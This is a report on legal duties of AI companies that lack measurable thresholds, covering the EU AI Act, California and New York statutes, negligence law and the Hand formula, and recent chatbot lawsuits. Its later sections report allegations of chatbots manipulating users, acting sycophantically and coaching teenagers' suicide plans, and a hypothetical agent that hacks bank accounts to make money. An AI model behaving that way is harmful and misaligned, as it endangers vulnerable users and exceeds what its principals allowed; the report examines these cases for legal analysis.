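# AI safety duties without a measurable threshold, and what counts as reasonable effort

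## What a safety duty without a measurable threshold is

In this report, an open-ended duty is a legal duty to reach a safety outcome or make an effort, with no number that determines when a company has met it. Many AI safety laws impose such duties, requiring companies to manage a risk, detect a kind of content or take care. Instead of a number, they use phrases such as "reasonable care", "state of the art" and "technically feasible". The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all have laws of this type. As of December 2026, none of the main ones has applied for two years.

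Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act is an example. It applies to providers, the companies that put an AI system on the market under their own name, when the system generates audio, images, video or text. Providers must mark the output in a format that software can read and make it detectable as artificial. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 50*, requires the marking and detection tools to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". In deciding what is feasible, a provider may consider the limits of each type of content, the cost, and the "generally acknowledged state of the art".

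Suppose a company's detector misses 5 percent of the images its generator made and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of all other images. If a newspaper checks 10,000 images, 100 of them from the generator, it will get 95 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so more than half of the alarms will be false. The company can reduce false alarms by making the detector more cautious, but the detector will then miss more of the generator's images. Article 50(2) does not specify which error matters more, how many of each are allowed, or whether to count them on clean files or on cropped screenshots.

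The European Commission (2026) addressed the last of these points in guidelines it adopted in July. It defines reliability as accurate identification "in nominal conditions" and robustness as accurate identification after common alterations and deliberate attacks, but gives no error rate for either. A voluntary code of practice on marking calls for "low error rates", according to the law firm summary PLMJ's *Code of Conduct on the transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), again with no figure for "low". A company cannot tell from any of these documents whether a 5 percent error rate is good enough.

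### Four kinds of safety rule

Lawmakers can also write safety rules that can be checked without judging how much safety is enough. Some rules prescribe equipment or a design. US regulations have required seat belts in new cars since 1968, and an inspector only has to look for the belt. Other rules set a numerical performance limit and leave the means open. Drinking water in the EU and the US may contain at most 10 micrograms of arsenic per litre, and a water company may use any filter that meets that limit.

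A rule can require an outcome without setting a number for it. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". High-risk systems are those in sensitive uses; the European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, lists CV-sorting software, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery among them. Article 15 also has the Commission encourage benchmarks, but these establish how to measure accuracy, not how much is appropriate. Providers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, so an employer that buys a CV-sorting tool will find a percentage in the manual, but nobody has set the percentage the tool should reach.

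The remaining kind of rule requires a management process. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers of high-risk systems to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, add what they learn from data after launch, adopt measures, and repeat the process for as long as the system is in use. A company that skips the process breaks the rule even if no one is hurt. It can also follow the process diligently and still sell a dangerous product.

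Article 9 guards against that by also requiring an outcome. The measures must bring the residual risk, the risk that remains after precautions, to a level that "is judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who makes that judgment. In practice the provider judges first, and an authority may disagree later. The AI Act also requires providers to test their systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", which the providers choose themselves.

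Statutes often mix duties that have a measurable threshold with duties that don't, sometimes within a sentence. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 covers intimate images, including AI-generated ones, published without the consent of the person shown. After a valid request, a platform has 48 hours to remove the image, a deadline anyone can check. The same provision requires "reasonable efforts" to find and remove known identical copies, and the deadline is little help in judging those efforts. A platform that searched for an hour and missed a copy may or may not have complied.

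### Duties to achieve a result and duties to make an effort

Lawyers in France and other civil-law countries distinguish a duty to achieve a result from a duty to make an effort. A carrier must deliver a parcel it accepts, so losing the parcel is itself a breach. A doctor must treat a patient competently but doesn't have to cure them, so if the patient dies, the family must still show that the treatment fell short. Either kind of duty can lack a measurable threshold. For example, a duty to achieve "appropriate" accuracy concerns a result and a duty to make "reasonable efforts" concerns effort, but neither sets a number.

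In 2026 the EU moved one AI duty away from requiring a result and towards requiring effort. Article 4 of the AI Act concerns AI literacy, the knowledge that staff need in order to use AI sensibly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, describes the old article as an obligation "to ensure AI literacy". That slightly overstates it, since the old wording already included "to their best extent". Companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. An employer that offers nothing therefore fails to comply. One that offers a decent course complies even if its staff learn little, though how good the course must be remains open.

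Article 50(2) is harder to classify. "Shall ensure" suggests a duty of result, but "as far as this is technically feasible" suggests a duty of effort. The European Commission treats feasibility as objective, so it depends on the available technology and not on the individual provider's resources. On that reading, a small company that did its best with a weak watermark can be in breach because a better one was on the market, while a company whose excellent watermark fails against a new attack may not be. Cost still matters, since the guidelines accept that some solutions are too expensive for a marginal gain. The duty looks most like a duty of effort judged by what the whole industry can do, not by the company's own capacity.

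Even an outright ban can contain an open-ended duty. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. For a system that its provider did not intend for this purpose, the ban applies only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to "reliably prevent" them. According to the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. Sufficient reduction, unlike prevention, allows for some images getting through, and the law gives no figure for how many.

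A duty can require a result while the fine for breaching it depends on effort. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission may fine a provider of general-purpose models only if it broke the rules "intentionally or negligently". Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. A developer that took reasonable care could therefore owe no fine, even if it fell short of the "adequate" cybersecurity that the Act requires for the most capable models.

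### Numbers that decide whom a law covers

The prominent numbers in AI laws determine which models and developers have duties, though readers often mistake them for safety limits. Under the best-known one, in *Article 51* of the EU AI Act (European Commission), a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps. The model then counts as one with systemic risk, and *Article 55* (copy hosted by the Future of Life Institute) requires its provider to test it, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft and tampering. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, starts at 10^26 operations and reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

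These scope thresholds determine who must comply, not how safe a model must be. A model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train falls under Article 55 in the EU but outside SB 53 in California, although it is equally dangerous in both places. Developers can cross a threshold without breaking a rule, and staying below it doesn't prove that a model is safe. The EU figure is a rough proxy even for scope. The Commission can designate a model below it if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, and must adjust the figure when necessary, for instance when better algorithms achieve the same capability with less computation.

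Two other sets of numbers can be mistaken for safety thresholds. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm, which must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This determines which harms a developer must plan for but sets no limit on how likely those harms may be. The statute also refers to thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which are closer to safety thresholds. But the developer picks them, since Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* describes them as thresholds "used by the large frontier developer".

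### The main duties, with dates and penalties

The table lists the main open-ended duties that apply to AI. The two laws at the bottom are about online platforms in general but also cover AI-generated material.

| Law | Operative words | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Residual risk "is judged to be acceptable" | National market surveillance authorities; the EU's AI Office for some systems | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, by type of system |
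| EU AI Act, Article 15 | "An appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" | As for Article 9 | As for Article 9 | As for Article 9 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | "Effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible" | As for Article 9 | As for Article 9 | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks"; "adequate" cybersecurity | European Commission, through the AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025; enforceable from 2 August 2026 |
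| California SB 53 | "Write, implement, comply with", and publish a frontier AI framework | California Attorney General | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Write, follow and publish a safety framework, on California's model | New York Attorney General | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations | 1 January 2027 |
| UK Online Safety Act | "Proportionate measures" against illegal content and harm to children | Ofcom, the communications regulator | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | 17 March 2025 (illegal content); 25 July 2025 (children) |
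| US Take It Down Act | "Reasonable efforts" to remove known identical copies | Federal Trade Commission | About $53,000 per violation | 19 May 2026 (platform duties) |

The penalty ceiling for Articles 9 and 15 comes from the general penalty clause, which SpringLex's *Article 99 Penalties* reproduces. For marking, the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives the same ceiling and adds that authorities can take a company's small size into account. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises systems whose maker also made the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions. It also supervises systems that belong to very large online platforms or search engines. The big chatbot makers therefore mostly fall under the AI Office's supervision.

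The version of New York's law that the legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban concerned an outcome but set no numerical threshold for it. Amendments replaced the ban with a required process.

The EU has postponed the dates for high-risk systems. Articles 9 and 15 were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the Act's listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit, and a year later to AI inside products already covered by EU product-safety law. The Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. It moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for the products, as the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

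The European Union says it postponed the duties because harmonised standards were late and because of delays in setting up national authorities and conformity checks. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that gives whoever follows it a legal presumption of compliance. The AI Act's drafters had counted on such standards to specify what words like "appropriate" require. Without the postponement, companies would have had to interpret those words without the standards.

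For some systems, the postponement may be permanent. The Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private firm's hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 and never gets a major redesign might never have to comply with Articles 9 and 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

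The dates for the duties on marking and on general-purpose models did not change. Providers of new generative systems have had to comply with the marking duty since 2 August 2026, and a four-month grace period for older systems ended on 2 December. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported.

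### Who supplies the missing content, and when

The legislature, a regulator, a court or the company itself can specify what an open-ended duty requires. They do so at different times, and the timing matters to the company as much as the requirement itself.

Legislatures often respond to a harm that has already spread, though they can act before any harm occurs. The EU added its ban on non-consensual intimate images after what the preamble calls the "widespread use" of systems that make them. Even then, it left others to decide what "reasonable and adequate" means.

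Regulators can issue guidelines and codes in advance, which help but do not settle what counts as compliance. In a commentary on the draft Article 50 guidelines, Conventus Law notes that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, though it expects national authorities to follow them closely. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), following the marking code is a recognised way to demonstrate compliance but not conclusive evidence of it. A company that does not follow the code has to show that its own methods are adequate, and the European Commission warns that such a company may get more requests for information.

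Regulators also clarify what a duty requires after the fact, case by case. When the AI Office suspects that a company it supervises has breached a duty, it must send the company preliminary findings before it decides, and explain what measures it thinks the company should take. For many companies, this may be the first time an official applies a word like "appropriate" to their own product. The company can offer commitments, which the Office can make binding. The Office must publish its decisions, so other companies can learn from them what the duty requires.

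Courts are usually the last to review a company's precautions. In a negligence case, a judge or jury decides whether the precautions were enough after harm has happened. In the EU, a company fined by the AI Office can challenge the fine at the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. Only occasionally can a court order a company to stop before anyone is hurt.

When a company releases an image generator, it is treating its detector's error rate as good enough. Similarly, a provider will have to set its own test thresholds under Article 9, and a developer writes its own framework under SB 53. The party that has to comply nearly always sets the first number, which stands until a regulator or a court rejects it.

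## Reasonable care: weighing a precaution against the harm it prevents

American courts have long reviewed companies' safety decisions under the law of negligence, which makes people liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Reasonable care means the precautions that a sensible person in the same position would take, given the likely harm and the cost of preventing it. The duty comes from court decisions, so it doesn't require a statute. In general, everyone owes it to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) conclude in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that AI developers already owe this duty.

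*Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) lists what an injured person must prove in a negligence claim: duty, breach, cause and injury. Suppose an AI agent that runs the pumps in a chemical plant opens the wrong valve and burns a worker. The worker must show that the agent's developer owed them a duty of care and breached it by taking less care than it should have. The worker must also show that proper care would have prevented the burn, and that the burn was a foreseeable result of the breach. Each point has to be more likely true than false. The injury is usually bodily harm or property damage, since courts often reject claims for lost profits alone.

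A negligence claim requires an injury. In Choi's example, a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket but is not liable for negligence. A company that releases a model without any safety testing is likewise not liable for negligence until the model hurts someone. By contrast, an authority enforcing Article 9 of the EU AI Act will be able to act before an injury occurs.

A jury normally decides whether there was a breach, and it holds everyone who does the same kind of work to the same standard. A hobbyist who trains a model must know what a sensible model-builder would know, so ignorance of a common technique is no excuse. Neither the hobbyist nor a large company has to adopt the newest research that few practitioners use.

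### The Hand formula

The best-known attempt to define breach comes from a court case about a shipping accident. On 4 January 1944, six barges broke loose from a Manhattan pier after men from a tug had adjusted their mooring lines. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in her hull. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had gone ashore the evening before and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. She sank with her cargo of flour. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner should bear part of the loss.

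Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L, for loss) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if

B < P × L.

Hand applied the formula without figures. He reasoned that the harbour was crowded, tugs were constantly moving barges in and out, and the January days were short. The owner should therefore have had someone aboard during working hours, and had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Hand left open whether an attendant had to stay at night, since the barge "must not be the bargee's prison".

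Taken literally, the formula compares the cost of a precaution with the whole expected loss. That is correct only if the precaution removes the whole risk, and most precautions don't. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of causing $500 million of harm, which is an expected loss of $10 million, and a $4 million test would lower the chance to 1.5 percent. Comparing $4 million with $10 million suggests that the company must buy the test, yet the test prevents only $2.5 million of expected harm. P should therefore be the reduction in probability that the precaution achieves. If P₀ is the chance of harm without it and P₁ the chance with it, reasonable care requires the precaution when

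B < (P₀ − P₁) × L.

A court has to weigh added precautions one at a time. Suppose one test costs $1 million and prevents $5 million of expected harm, while another costs $3 million and prevents a further $1 million. Together they cost $4 million and prevent $6 million, so the pair passes even though the second test costs more than the harm it prevents. If the second test cost $6 million, the pair would fail, and a company could use that to excuse skipping the first test too. Two tests that catch mostly the same flaws prevent less harm together than their separate figures suggest, so a court should judge the second by what it adds once the first is in place.

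Suppose a developer is deciding whether to hire an outside firm to test a model before release. The test costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $500 million harm by 0.5 percentage points. This reduces the expected harm by 0.005 × $500 million, or $2.5 million, which is more than the test costs, so reasonable care requires it.

This result depends on the figure of 0.5, which nobody can measure well. If experts can say only that the cut lies between 0.1 and 1 point, the saving lies between $0.5 million and $5 million. The test is worth buying only if the cut is above 0.4 points. The injured person's expert might honestly estimate 0.6 and the company's expert might just as honestly estimate 0.3, and the jury's choice between them would decide the case. Accident records would hardly help, because telling a 1 percent risk from a 0.6 percent risk would take thousands of comparable releases with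 the test and thousands without.

The formula gives a clear answer when a precaution costs far more or far less than the harm it is expected to prevent. Anywhere in that range, it requires a $50,000 test but not a $20 million one. The formula gives a dollar spent on precaution the same weight as a dollar of harm, whereas the British test of gross disproportion favours precaution.

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so the jury would not have to make the estimate. The developer would have to make the estimate instead, because it would pay for the harm either way. Choi objects that this works only if developers know how to prevent harm at a sensible cost. If they don't, strict liability only makes the activity more expensive.

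### Industry custom as evidence

A jury that can't estimate probabilities can still look at what other companies do. The leading case on how much common practice counts is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another shipping case that Hand wrote the opinion for, in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. They passed a sheltered anchorage in Delaware, ran into a gale and lost a barge each. Four other tows had put in at the anchorage, at least three of them after receiving a weather report. The two tugs missed the forecasts because their only radios were their masters' private sets, which weren't working.

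Only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner could say it had done what most of the trade did. Hand held it liable anyway. Common practice is usually prudent, he wrote, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and courts must ultimately decide what is required. He stressed that a suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and gave great protection.

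The case did not strictly need so broad a rule. Hand noted that there was "no custom at all" about radios, since some tugs had them and others didn't. Later courts adopted the rule anyway. Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*, a list of citing cases, includes a 2023 federal ruling and quotes a 2013 appeal decision in which the court said that even formal industry standards do not settle whether a company was negligent. In a 1996 decision on the list, the court cautioned against finding, without good reason, that a whole industry has lagged.

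Under this rule, if every AI developer skipped a cheap and reliable test, none could defend itself by pointing to the others. If one developer ran the test, its competitors would have to explain why they didn't, because Hand thought that when some firms found a device necessary, the rest were "too slack". Developers wouldn't have to copy every practice of the most cautious one, though. A radio cost little, and a precaution that delays a product by a year would need a much larger benefit to justify it.

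### Whether AI has practices to compare

Choi doubts that AI developers share enough settled practices for a court to judge one of them against the rest. He argues that reasonableness works better as a standard when a community agrees on its norms than when opinion is deeply divided. He points to ordinary software, where long efforts to define "reasonable" development have produced rival camps and little evidence that any approach is safer. The main US government guidance for AI, the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment" and states that experts lack agreed methods of measurement. In the example of the $2 million test, the two experts would disagree about both the size of the cut and how to measure it.

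He suggests that courts might instead apply the "customary care" standard they use for doctors and lawyers. Under that standard, a professional is liable only for departing from an established custom, and where there are several schools of thought, following a minority one is enough. A developer that used only its own staff to attack its models before release would not be liable for that choice if a recognised part of the field worked the same way. Choi maintains that this is still more than self-regulation, because experts would have to testify in court about what the industry does, and some practices are so poor that no school would defend them.

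Choi himself gives reasons to expect more agreement. Commercial AI systems use similar techniques, and the community of developers is small. Four months earlier, Van der Merwe and colleagues saw best practices emerging, and noted that courts generally treat a failure to follow such practices as strong evidence of negligence. In 2026 New York's legislature found that the major developers had made publishing safety frameworks an industry best practice. But it is much harder for developers to agree on which tests a framework should contain than to agree to publish one.

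*The T.J. Hooper* also suggests an answer to Choi. Hand had no custom to rely on and judged the radios by their cost, reliability and benefit. A court could do the same for an AI precaution that is cheap and obviously useful, such as restricting which employees can copy a dangerous model. Relying on customary care would also let the industry set its own test, which Hand refused to allow. With so few frontier developers, a "custom" might be the habit of three or four competitors that all want to keep costs down. Even doctors cannot always rely on custom. In *Helling v. Carey*, a 1974 Washington State case that also appears in Go Syfert, the court held eye doctors negligent for omitting a routine glaucoma test, although their profession did not require it for patients under 40.

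Choi's argument is therefore strongest for close calls, where the verdict depends on a probability that experts can't agree how to measure. It is weaker when a developer skipped a cheap and plainly effective precaution.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a user tells an AI agent to make money, and it does so by hacking into bank accounts, as in an example from van der Merwe and colleagues. If no agent has done this before, there is no accident record from which to estimate P, but the developer still can't treat P as zero. Theft by computer is a known kind of harm, and according to Choi, the precise manner of an injury doesn't matter as long as its general nature was foreseeable.

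Van der Merwe and colleagues add that warnings from experts, and the companies' own statements, help show that criminal misuse of AI is foreseeable. A developer that publishes a list of dangers will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen one of them. But they call foreseeability a "nebulous and pliable concept", and some courts have shielded gun makers from liability even for foreseeable misuse. Choi thinks a developer has a better defence if someone else retrained its model and the model then behaved very differently. Victims of a kind of harm that nobody had described would probably get nothing under negligence law.

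The formula works better when the possible loss exceeds the company's assets, but the company then has too little financial incentive to follow it. Take a developer worth $1 billion whose model could cause $50 billion of harm. A $10 million precaution that cuts the chance of that harm by 0.1 percentage points prevents $50 million of expected harm, so reasonable care clearly requires it. But the developer can't lose more than its $1 billion, so the precaution saves it only $1 million in expected damages. It is financially better off skipping the precaution and going bankrupt if the harm occurs. Strict liability would leave the same incentive problem. Judges also sometimes limit liability for enormous losses because they consider full liability unfair. Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore recommend adding rules that apply before any harm occurs.

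Some precautions work only if competitors take them as well. For example, five developers might have models that could help a criminal write a computer worm, and a filter to prevent this might cost each developer $2 million. The criminal can use any model without a filter, so the filters help only if all five developers add them. Together, the five filters would cost $10 million and cut the chance of a $500 million attack by 3 percentage points, an expected saving of $15 million. But under the Hand formula, the first four developers have no duty to add a filter, because each would spend $2 million and prevent no harm. Only the fifth filter would be worth its cost when judged alone.

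The victim would also have trouble proving causation, since any of the five developers could reply that the criminal would have used a rival's model instead. *The T.J. Hooper* is little help because a radio protected the tug that carried it regardless of what the other tugs did. A statute can bind all five at once. It can also limit the excuse that the same help was available elsewhere, as a 2024 California bill would have done.

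### Reasonable care in California's SB 1047

That bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have made reasonable care a statutory duty for developers of the most expensive models. Its final text mainly covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol and take "reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" against critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million of damage. Harm did not count if it came from information that ordinary people could reasonably find from sources other than covered models, so a developer could not have relied on this exception by showing that a rival's covered model gave out the same instructions.

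The bill also prohibited the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. This test differs from reasonable care because it concerns the remaining risk, not the effort made to reduce it. A developer that had taken every sensible precaution would still have had to withhold a model if the remaining risk was unreasonable.

The bill named four considerations for judging reasonable care, all of them "relevant but not conclusive":

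- the quality of the developer's safety protocol
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- whether it was better or worse than those of developers of comparably powerful models
- how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks

The comparison with other developers is evidence but doesn't settle the matter, which is how Hand treated custom. None of the considerations requires a calculation. In a dispute over the $2 million test, a court could have asked whether comparable developers bought such tests and whether this developer had studied the risk before declining to buy one.

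Earlier versions of California's SB 1047 required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), opponents were wrong to describe this as a demand for proof, because the bill expressly said that reasonable assurance did not mean full certainty. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, changed the standard to "reasonable care" in August 2024. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, Nathan Calvin explained that models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. Brookings judged that the change probably made the bill less rigorous but more predictable, because courts have applied reasonable care for hundreds of years.

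Under SB 1047, California's Attorney General could have sued without waiting for a victim to sue. But the August amendments limited the main fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones. Brookings argued that the bill largely clarified a duty developers already had under negligence law.

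Governor Gavin Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, criticised the bill for selecting models by size and cost, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and for applying strict standards to even the most basic uses of large ones. He did not object to reasonable care as a standard, but SB 53, which he signed the following year, contains no general duty of reasonable care. It instead requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework.

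### How New York dropped "unreasonable risk"

New York's legislature tried a similar approach in June 2025, when it passed the RAISE Act. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required large developers to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" and banned them from deploying a model if doing so would create such a risk. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain weapons or from crimes that a model committed without meaningful human intervention. The act did not define "unreasonable" and, unlike SB 1047, gave courts no list of considerations.

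Governor Kathy Hochul proposed changes to New York's RAISE Act that Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes as a complete rewrite. Legislators at first refused to weaken the bill so much, and their leaders won some changes to her proposal. She signed the original text in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. Michael Atleson, a DLA Piper lawyer quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, called the act's safeguard duties "fundamentally different" from rules that only require a company to describe its risks.

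The amended version, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, removed the deployment ban, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. It replaces "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk" as SB 53 defines it, and that definition also sets no limit on how likely such a harm may be.

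In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Assembly's print of the amendment mentions "due care" only in the legislature's opening findings. These state that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but they impose no duty. The binding sections require a developer to publish a framework, comply with it and report serious incidents.

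Suppose a developer's tests show that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but the developer's own lax framework permits release anyway. Under the June 2025 text, the Attorney General could have argued that the release created an unreasonable risk. Under the amended text, the release does not violate the act if the developer describes the risk honestly, follows its framework and files the required reports. Victims cannot sue for violations of the amended act, but they keep their rights under other laws. If the model later hurts someone, the developer's duty of care comes from ordinary negligence law, which plaintiffs have begun to invoke against AI companies.

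## How courts are judging the care taken by AI companies

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. Hers was one of the first negligence suits against a chatbot company. Dozens of suits have followed, most of them against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. As far as public reports show, no jury has yet decided whether a chatbot's maker took reasonable care.

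Most rulings so far decide only whether a case may continue. In these rulings, the judge assumes the plaintiff's account of the facts is true and asks whether it would justify a remedy. A company that loses such a ruling can still win at trial.

| Suit | Court and filing date | What a court has decided | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Federal court, Florida, October 2024 | Most claims could proceed (May 2025) | Settlement announced January 2026 |
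| *Raine v. OpenAI* and later ChatGPT suits | San Francisco Superior Court, from August 2025 | Twelve suits go forward together (February 2026) | No known verdict |
| Wrongful-death suit over two deaths | Federal court, San Francisco | The suit need not wait for the state cases (April 2026) | No known verdict |
| Seven Tumbler Ridge suits | Federal court, San Francisco, April 2026 | No known ruling on care | No known verdict |
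| Three Florida State University suits | Federal court, Florida | No known ruling on care | OpenAI has asked for dismissal |
| Florida v. OpenAI | State court, June 2026 | The case belongs in state court (September 2026) | Florida has asked for an emergency order |
| Eight more states v. OpenAI | Eight state courts, October 2026 | No known ruling | Early stage |
| Four nonprofits v. five AI developers | San Francisco Superior Court, November 2026 | No known ruling | Early stage |

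None of the rulings against OpenAI concerns the standard of care. The February order grouped similar cases for efficiency (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In April a federal judge declined to pause a separate suit because the state cases would not resolve all its claims (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The Florida ruling settled only which court should hear the case (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026).

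### Missing precautions in the chatbot cases

In her lawsuit, Garcia said Character.AI exposed children to humanlike characters without adequate age limits and did not step in when her son spoke of suicide. On the day she sued, the company announced a pop-up that directs users who mention self-harm to a crisis line. A year later, it stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats. Both changes suggest that the precautions were available and affordable.

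A jury may not hear about such fixes, though. Federal evidence rules bar a plaintiff from using a later fix to prove negligence, since companies might otherwise hesitate to make their products safer. The plaintiff can still use the fix to show that the precaution was feasible if the company disputes its feasibility. California has a similar rule for negligence, but its Supreme Court held in 1974 that the rule does not cover strict product liability. A California court could therefore exclude evidence of the pop-up on a negligence claim but admit it on a strict liability claim in the same trial.

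Character.AI's maker answered that the chatbot's output was speech, which the US Constitution protects. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was not prepared to treat it as speech at that stage. She let the product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The headline of *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) therefore overstates the ruling. Tech Justice Law, which represents Garcia, notes that the judge also kept the company's founders and Google in the case. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026 without disclosing its terms, so the case is unlikely to produce a verdict on care.

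In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged 377 of the boy's messages for self-harm content. If that is true, detecting the danger would have required almost no extra effort from OpenAI.

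Deciding how to act on a flag is harder when a user may be suicidal than when someone asks for a copyrighted song. Wrongly refusing to reproduce a song does little harm, but cutting off a suicidal person might leave them more alone. A court would have to compare responses such as ending the chat, alerting a parent or repeating a crisis number. OpenAI published a list of planned improvements on the day the Raines sued and introduced parental controls a month later.

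OpenAI mainly disputes causation. Its court filing says that ChatGPT told the boy to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). The referrals support both sides, because they show that a safeguard was working but also that the system repeatedly detected the danger while the conversations continued.

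The defence that a user was already at risk will not fit every case. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, had no history of mental health problems before his suicide, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which filed suit for his family in October. His father questions why a chatbot should talk to children at all. Keeping every minor off ChatGPT would cost OpenAI much more than a filter, because it would lose those users and have to check everyone else's age.

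Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that a North Carolina couple is suing Google. They say that Google negligently supplied a dangerous version of its Gemini chatbot on school laptops and that the chatbot coached their 13-year-old daughter's suicide plan. The age question is easier in this case because a school knows how old its pupils are, so Google could hardly argue that it had no practical way to identify child users.

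In seven suits from November 2025, other plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) quotes that wording from a press release. The Raines allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch ahead of Google. More testing was plainly possible, and would mainly have delayed the launch. Internal warnings would help to prove that OpenAI knew of the risk, but employees can be wrong, and a jury would need to see what the warnings were based on. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported that the families were still finding out whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

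### When a company should report a user

Families of people shot at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 say OpenAI should have told the police about the shooter. Her account had been flagged for "gun violence activity and planning" months before the attack, according to the suits described by Michigan Public (2026). The families' law firm, Edelson, says about twelve employees saw "an imminent risk of serious harm" and company leaders overruled them. OpenAI banned the account but did not call the police, and the shooter opened another one.

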